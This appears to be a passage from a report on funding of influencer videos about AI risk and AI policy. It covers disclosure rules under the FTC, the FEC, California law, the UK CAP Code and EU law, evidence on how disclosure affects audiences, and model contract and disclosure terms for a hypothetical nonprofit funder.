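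| FLI's accelerator | 30 media projects | FLI chooses the projects; script approval not reported | Not reported | Documented |
| FLI, through People First | Members of the public | Common framework and revisions before posting | FLI announced the campaign; labels on posts not reported | Documented, terms second-hand |
| Frame Fellowship | About a dozen creators | 60% of output on AI and society | Not reported | Documented |
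| Center for AI Safety | Creators of sponsored videos | Not reported | Campaign states that creators must label them | Documented |
| Unnamed client of a lobbying firm | Sabine Hossenfelder, who refused | Script, sources and delivery | Nothing, since no video followed | Her account only |
| Irreplaceable, donors unnamed | Organisers, at $2,000 a week | Organisers work for the campaign | No donors on its public pages | Pay documented, backer inferred |
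| Build American AI | TikTok creators, at $5,000 a video | Scripts, "suggested" in one account | Some advertising labels, often without the funder | Reported by WIRED |
| Unknown clients of Urban Legend | More than 80 accounts on X | A chosen article to promote | One post labelled as an advertisement | Payment inferred |
| OpenAI | Instagram creators | Not reported | Partner hashtags | Documented |
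| Google and Microsoft | Creators, at $400,000 to $600,000 a campaign | Not reported | Not reported | Unnamed sources |

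## Disclosing funders and protecting editorial independence

For most of the deals in that table, nobody has reported what viewers were told about the funding. American law seldom requires disclosure, because its rules on paid endorsements cover products, its rules on political advertising cover elections, and a paid warning about AI usually falls under neither.

In an invented example, a nonprofit called the Halden Fund wants governments to halt the most advanced AI research. It pays an American science channel $40,000 for a 20-minute video on how AI could cause human extinction. The video doesn't mention a political candidate or promote a product or service.

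### Which rules reach the video

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, sets the best-known standard. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a promotional message "for a product" that people are likely to take as the speaker's own view. A speaker must disclose any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. The Halden Fund has no product, so there is no seller whose connection would need disclosing. The FTC's authority is also limited to commercial speech, according to the watchdog group Truth in Advertising.

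Industry funding is harder to classify. The guides count a company or a whole industry as a "product", so a video praising American AI might count as an endorsement if AI companies paid for it. A paid attack can be illegal even though it isn't an endorsement. The FTC gives the example of an exterminator who buys fake bad reviews of competitors. A chip company that secretly paid influencers to disparage a rival could face a similar complaint.

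The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires political advertisements to state who paid for them. In 2024 it extended this rule to more kinds of online advertising, but exempted cases where someone "is paid to create or share political content" (Campaign Legal Center, *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications*, 2025). A campaign must therefore identify itself if it buys an advertisement on YouTube, but not if it pays a YouTuber to make the same points. The FEC reasoned that influencers are expressing themselves even when paid, according to Weber (2026) in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission’s Dark Money Loophole*, though two commissioners disagreed.

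When the FEC first exempted paid bloggers, in 2006, it also relied on campaigns to report their payments. But the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, says these reports usually name only the agency that hired the influencer. The Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to one such agency, and voters couldn't trace any of it to a particular post.

Closing this loophole would not help the Halden Fund's viewers. The petition concerns election spending, and a bill that Representative Mark Takano introduced in June covers only people paid by a candidate or political committee, according to *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

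The same investigation found that four states have their own disclosure rules, which cover only state and local contests. The Texas Ethics Commission voted for one in 2024, according to The Nightly's *The new dark money*. A 2023 California law requires sponsored political posts to disclose the sponsorship and who paid, and requires payers to tell creators about this duty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As influencers rise in politics, some call for tighter regulations on payments* (2026). In September 2026, California added fines of up to $5,000 a post. Enforcement has been mild so far; the state's regulator investigated undisclosed posts for Tom Steyer's campaign for governor and closed the case without fines.

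Britain's advertising code, the CAP Code, requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements. It exempts advertising whose main purpose is to influence an election or referendum, but not campaigning on other issues. The Advertising Standards Authority treats a creator's post as an advertisement when the sponsor paid for it and had some control over the content. Oddly, a fund that pays for a video brings it under the code by insisting on approving the script, but may have no duty to label the video if it leaves the content to the creator.

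The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, goes furthest in regulating issue campaigns. It covers paid messages designed to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process, and requires a label naming the sponsor and a notice with details such as the amount paid. Influencer content has been easy to miss in Europe too, and Liberties, a civil-liberties network that monitored election advertising in six EU countries in 2024, called it a blind spot.

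Platforms add their own rules. If a creator declares a paid promotion, YouTube displays a notice at the start of the video, but the notice doesn't name the payer. YouTube's *Watching videos with paid product placements, sponsorships and endorsements* defines sponsorship as money from "a company", so it is unclear whether money from a nonprofit counts. TikTok bans paid political content, although in 2021 it allowed nonprofits to run non-partisan advertisements for causes, according to the Mozilla Foundation.

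Applied to the Halden video, these rules leave a large gap:

| Rule | Must the channel disclose the payment? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| FTC guides | No | The fee also covers praise for a book or film that viewers pay for |
| FEC rule | No | The fund buys advertising space for an election message |
| California law | No | The video tells Californians how to vote on a state ballot measure about AI |
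| UK CAP Code | Not if the fund has no control over the content | The fund approves the script |
| EU regulation | Probably not | The video asks Europeans to press for a particular AI law |
| YouTube's notice | Unclear | The creator can declare the payment anyway |

### What creators and funders do in practice

In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether influencers would hide payments. It invented a consulting firm and emailed 60 American political influencers, offering $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate who suited their politics. They would have to conceal the payment. According to *Pay to Say* (2026), NewsGuard's report on the test, 35% agreed.

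Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) reports that 21 of 60 influencers (35%) replied that they were interested and didn't object to hiding the payment, five declined and two asked questions about the secrecy. The other 32 apparently didn't answer. NewsGuard then interviewed 12 interested influencers or their representatives by phone, and nine confirmed that they would hide the payment. Three of the nine were talent managers, and one manager later disputed that these conversations amounted to accepting a deal. NewsGuard commissioned no videos and paid nobody, so the results show only what people said they would do.

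So 15% of the people approached explicitly agreed, and 75% of those who replied were open to the offer. With only 60 people, the margin of error on the 35% is about 12 points. All of them were political influencers, so the test is weak evidence about science channels. It also shows how such an offer can go wrong for a sponsor. Heather Overstreet, a conservative creator from Missouri, asked the callers whether they knew they were "technically not allowed to do that", and later posted a recording of the conversation.

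Real funders have asked for similar secrecy. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in June an agency offered a Michigan creator paid work on the rising cost of living and told her by email that "disclosure is not required" and that the funder, a group linked to a Democratic super PAC, would not be mentioned. The group said it had followed the FEC's rules, which it said the email explained. Contracts for the Chorus programme, which offered Democratic influencers up to $8,000 a month, reportedly barred participants from revealing the payments. Participants also had to arrange interviews with lawmakers through Chorus, according to the Cobb County Courier.

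The closest parallel to AI advocacy is a campaign about drug policy. In 2025 Alex Bruesewitz, a former Trump campaign aide, urged the president on X to reclassify marijuana as a less dangerous drug. Hindustan Times' *Washington’s New Lobbyists* reports that a political committee funded by the legal marijuana industry had just paid him $300,000, which his post didn't mention. Trump ordered the reclassification that December. The White House said Trump had heard from many people, so the payment may have made no difference, but readers of the post couldn't take it into account.

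*Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) summarises a study published in October 2026 by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, and a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh. The study found that marketing firms, talent agencies and online marketplaces now act as intermediaries between political funders and creators, and that funders can hire groups of influencers to make a subject look popular. Fees run from a few hundred dollars to $30,000 a post, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media stars are getting paid to take sides*. The study also found that creators often believe what they are paid to say. Disclosure is still useful in those cases, because pay can affect how often creators mention a subject and which objections they leave out.

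Secret funding also harms people who take no money. Linzer and colleagues report that commenters now routinely accuse unpaid creators of having been bought. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, told User Mag in *No, Creators Don't Deserve to Be Paid for This* that paid posts make it harder for unpaid speakers to be believed. A secret campaign could therefore damage the credibility of an AI researcher who makes videos in her spare time and has no part in it.

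Platform rules sometimes push creators towards hiding payments. An earlier CDT report found that some creators avoid the official labels because these can trigger automatic enforcement against political advertising, according to CADE Project's *New CDT report maps how influencers are reshaping US political messaging*. Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California paid one influencer $22,000. The influencer said they had agreed to disclose the payment in TikTok's comments because TikTok removes paid political posts. The disclosure ended up in a section for comments flagged as potentially offensive.

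Public records won't fill the gap for AI videos. The Miami Herald reports that much of the money reaching political creators comes from nonprofit advocacy groups that don't have to report their spending. Some creator agencies seem confused about which rules apply. Currant Social's *FEC Disclosure for Political & Advocacy Content* lists nonprofits' awareness campaigns under the FEC, even though the FEC regulates election spending. Its practical advice is better. It acknowledges that no law requires disclosure but says organisations should never press creators to hide a payment.

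### What disclosure does to an audience

Funders have some reason to fear disclosure. In a 2020 meta-analysis of research on sponsored content, Martin Eisend and colleagues found that disclosure made people more likely to recognise the content as advertising and to resist it, and lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. Most of this research concerns commercial brands. Viewers may be more accepting of a nonprofit, or less so if they expect charities to be neutral.

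The downside of disclosing sponsorship is hard to measure outside a laboratory, as a study of the livestreaming site Twitch shows. *Signaling in Paid Product Placements* (Li, 2026) analysed 1,143 streamers between 2021 and 2023, including about 11,000 sessions sponsored by game developers. Streamers disclosed the sponsorship prominently in only 14% of these sessions. The sessions with prominent disclosure had about 7% more viewers than the other sponsored sessions, which could suggest that disclosure has no downside.

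But the streamers usually chose when to disclose prominently, and Li argues that they did so when the sponsor suited them. Li therefore looked for cases where the choice probably wasn't theirs. Developers sometimes require prominent disclosure in their contracts, so a streamer was more likely to have been told to disclose if other streamers sponsored by the same game had recently done so. By this estimate, prominent disclosure reduced new followers by about 74 for every 1,000 people watching, a loss roughly equal to what an average session gains.

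The estimate is uncertain because it is barely significant (p = 0.04), one of the alternative calculations narrowly misses significance, and all the calculations assume that developers didn't impose disclosure on the campaigns they expected to go badly. Li also compared prominent disclosure with less prominent disclosure, not with undisclosed sponsorship. For funders, the most useful implication is that a sponsorship should suit the channel. Viewers of a science programme might accept sponsorship by a research charity more easily than viewers of a cooking programme would.

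Some people object to the payment itself. Linzer and colleagues report that in a July 2026 survey by the Rainey Center, 48% of respondents said campaigns shouldn't be allowed to pay influencers to promote candidates, even if the payment is disclosed. A mother with more than 47,500 Instagram followers posted a disclosed advertisement against California's proposed billionaire tax. One commenter called her a "sell out" and another reported unfollowing her, while others agreed with her. Both examples concern election campaigns, and viewers may be less suspicious of a charity.

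Nobody appears to have tested the effect of naming an AI safety nonprofit, or any similar funder, at the start of an explainer. A test could show people the same video with or without the disclosure, and tell a third group about the payment a week later. It should focus on trust in the creator, because an effect on opinion may be hard to detect. If the video changes opinion by d = 0.1 and disclosure removes a quarter of that, detecting the difference of 0.025 would take nearly 13,000 people per group, even with a good pre-measure. Discovering a hidden payment may have a much larger effect on trust, which a far smaller sample could detect.

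Until someone runs that test, a funder can only compare the two risks using assumptions. Suppose it pays for ten videos, each of which would produce 3,200 lasting changes of mind, the earlier estimate for a collaboration with 1.6 million views. If disclosing the funding reduces the effect by a quarter, the ten videos would produce 24,000 changes. Without disclosure, they would produce 32,000 if the funding stayed secret, but 16,000 if one payment became public, journalists examined the rest and half the effect disappeared.

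Secrecy and openness then do equally well when there is a 50% chance that at least one payment becomes public. With ten videos, that means about a 7% chance for each. Every deal involves a creator, often a manager and an agency, and sometimes other creators who turned the offer down, so a 7% chance of exposure is easy to reach. The researchers who traced the influencers promoting Nvidia's chip sales needed only the links in public posts. Different assumptions would give a different threshold, and a funder who pays for one video is less likely to be exposed than one who pays for ten. The calculation also leaves out the interests of viewers, who need to know who paid in order to judge the video, whether or not secrecy would work.

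### Terms for a grant or sponsorship

Disclosure tells viewers that a funder might have influenced a video. A contract can limit how much influence it has. Here is how the Halden Fund could word one:

| Subject | Clause |
|---|---|
| Script | The channel decides the script, title and thumbnail. The fund will not ask to approve them. |
| Facts | The channel will send the fund a list of its factual claims before filming. The fund may comment in writing within five working days. The channel decides what to change. |
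| Criticism | The channel may criticise the fund and interview its opponents, in this video or any other, during and after this contract. |
| Payment | The fund will pay half on signing and half on publication of a video of at least 15 minutes on the agreed subject, whatever the video concludes. |
| Origin of the money | If another donor gave the fund money for this video, the fund will name that donor. |
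| Publication | The channel will publish this contract, including the fee, and link to it below the video. |
| Disclosure | The channel will state who paid, aloud and on screen, in the first 30 seconds. Both sides will repeat this on any clip they post. |

Under the clause on facts, the fund sees a list of factual claims instead of the script, because comments on a script soon become requests about tone. A funder who knows the subject can still catch errors in the list, such as a success rate given without its 50% condition. If the channel keeps a claim the fund thinks is wrong, the fund can say so publicly but can't withhold the second payment. The channel should also have an outside reader check the list, since a funder has less reason to correct errors that favour its own side.

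Naming the original donor matters when money passes through an intermediary, as in the offer Sabine Hossenfelder described. Creators can't disclose a funder they don't know, so an intermediary's refusal to name the donor is a reason to turn the money down.

The clause on clips follows the FTC's approach to product endorsements. In one of the FTC's examples, a clinic reposts a tennis player's praise for its laser surgery and has to disclose their relationship again, because people who see the repost may not have seen the original. The FTC also advises advertisers to tell endorsers about disclosure, monitor whether they comply and act if they don't. A nonprofit could do the same even if the law doesn't require it.

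### What to say, and where

An adequate disclosure for the Halden video takes about 20 seconds to read aloud:

> The Halden Fund, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI research, paid us $40,000 to make this video. The fund chose the subject, and we wrote the script. It could comment on our facts but couldn't change anything. You can read the contract in the description.

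An evasive one might appear after the closing argument:

> This video was made possible by our friends at the Halden Fund, who care about a safe future for everyone. Check them out below!

The evasive version could mislead viewers even if every word were true. They might think the fund supports the channel in general, perhaps with a small donation, and would not learn that the fund campaigns for the policy the video has just made seem necessary. The word "friends" also makes a business arrangement sound personal. Adding the amount would help, but viewers most need to know what the funder wants.

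The timing of a disclosure matters as much as its wording. The average viewer of AI in Context's first video watched 29% of it, so most would have missed a statement at the end. The FTC's standard for product endorsements is a good guide. It requires a disclosure to be hard to miss, and its examples reject disclosures found only on a creator's profile page, hidden behind a link labelled "more", or made during a programme's closing credits. In another example, even a platform's own label fails, because the text is small, pale and on screen for only five seconds. The channel should therefore turn on YouTube's notice and make the spoken statement as well.

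Late disclosure has the same weakness. The Shade Room, an Instagram page with 28 million followers, promoted one of Steyer's proposals in May and added a disclosure note to the post six days later, according to Semafor's *California influencer disclosures offer a glimpse*. The campaign had paid it $25,000. Most people who saw the post probably did so before the note was added.

### How newsrooms handle donors

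Nonprofit newsrooms have faced this problem for longer than YouTube channels. The Institute for Nonprofit News, an American association, requires its members to name donors who give $5,000 or more in a year and to keep editorial decisions independent of donors. PBS, the American public broadcaster, has a stricter test for programme funding, and considers both whether a funder controlled the content and whether the public could reasonably think so. PBS might therefore reject a programme about AI extinction paid for entirely by the Halden Fund, even if the fund never saw a script.

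A YouTube channel can easily copy the rule on naming donors. Protecting independence is harder, because a newsroom can have one person raise money and another edit stories, while a creator often does both. She may be negotiating next year's grant while writing a section that criticises the fund. Her contract with the funder therefore needs to be more explicit than a newsroom's might be, and publishing it lets viewers compare its terms with the finished video.

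Funding should be disclosed even when the work is independent. In an FTC example, a drug company pays an outside organisation to study its product. Even if the researchers design and run the study themselves, the company's advertisements should mention the payment, because knowing about it could affect how much weight people give the results. Well-meaning payers can neglect disclosure too. New York City pays influencers to explain matters such as voting and health care, and Schiffrin (2026), in *Bodega cats, voting rights, and freezing the rent*, found that disclosure on the resulting videos was inconsistent.

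Creators have started to write their own disclosure rules. Rynn Reed, founder of the organising hub Creator Congress, introduced a code of conduct this summer that requires members to reveal when someone pays them, whether or not the law does. A similar code for AI channels would work only if it covered money from both safety groups and the AI industry.

### What the funder gets

A funder could object that these terms leave it paying for nothing. It can't approve the script, and the video might criticise it or conclude that the danger is exaggerated. This is a serious worry for a campaign group that answers to donors.

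The fund still chooses the subject, the creator and the date, and it can watch fifty of the channel's earlier videos before signing. It also gets 20 minutes on a subject that the channel's viewers might otherwise never have come across. It can estimate how much a hostile video would reduce the effect of a series. If one video in ten persuaded people as strongly in the opposite direction, the series would have 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% of the effect of ten friendly ones.

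Sponsor control also has drawbacks. ControlAI reached far more people through an established creator than on its own channel, where it decided everything. Creators are also valuable to sponsors largely because their followers trust them. Nobody has tested whether visible sponsor control destroys that trust, but viewers who learn that a sponsor wrote the script have good reason to treat the video as an advertisement. A funder who needs exact wording should buy an advertisement and put its own name on it.

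Even with these terms, a creator who hopes for another grant may soften her criticism without being asked, and no clause can prevent that. A funder can reduce this pressure by committing money for two or three years at once. A channel can reduce it by finding several funders and stating in its description when one supplies more than, say, a quarter of its income.
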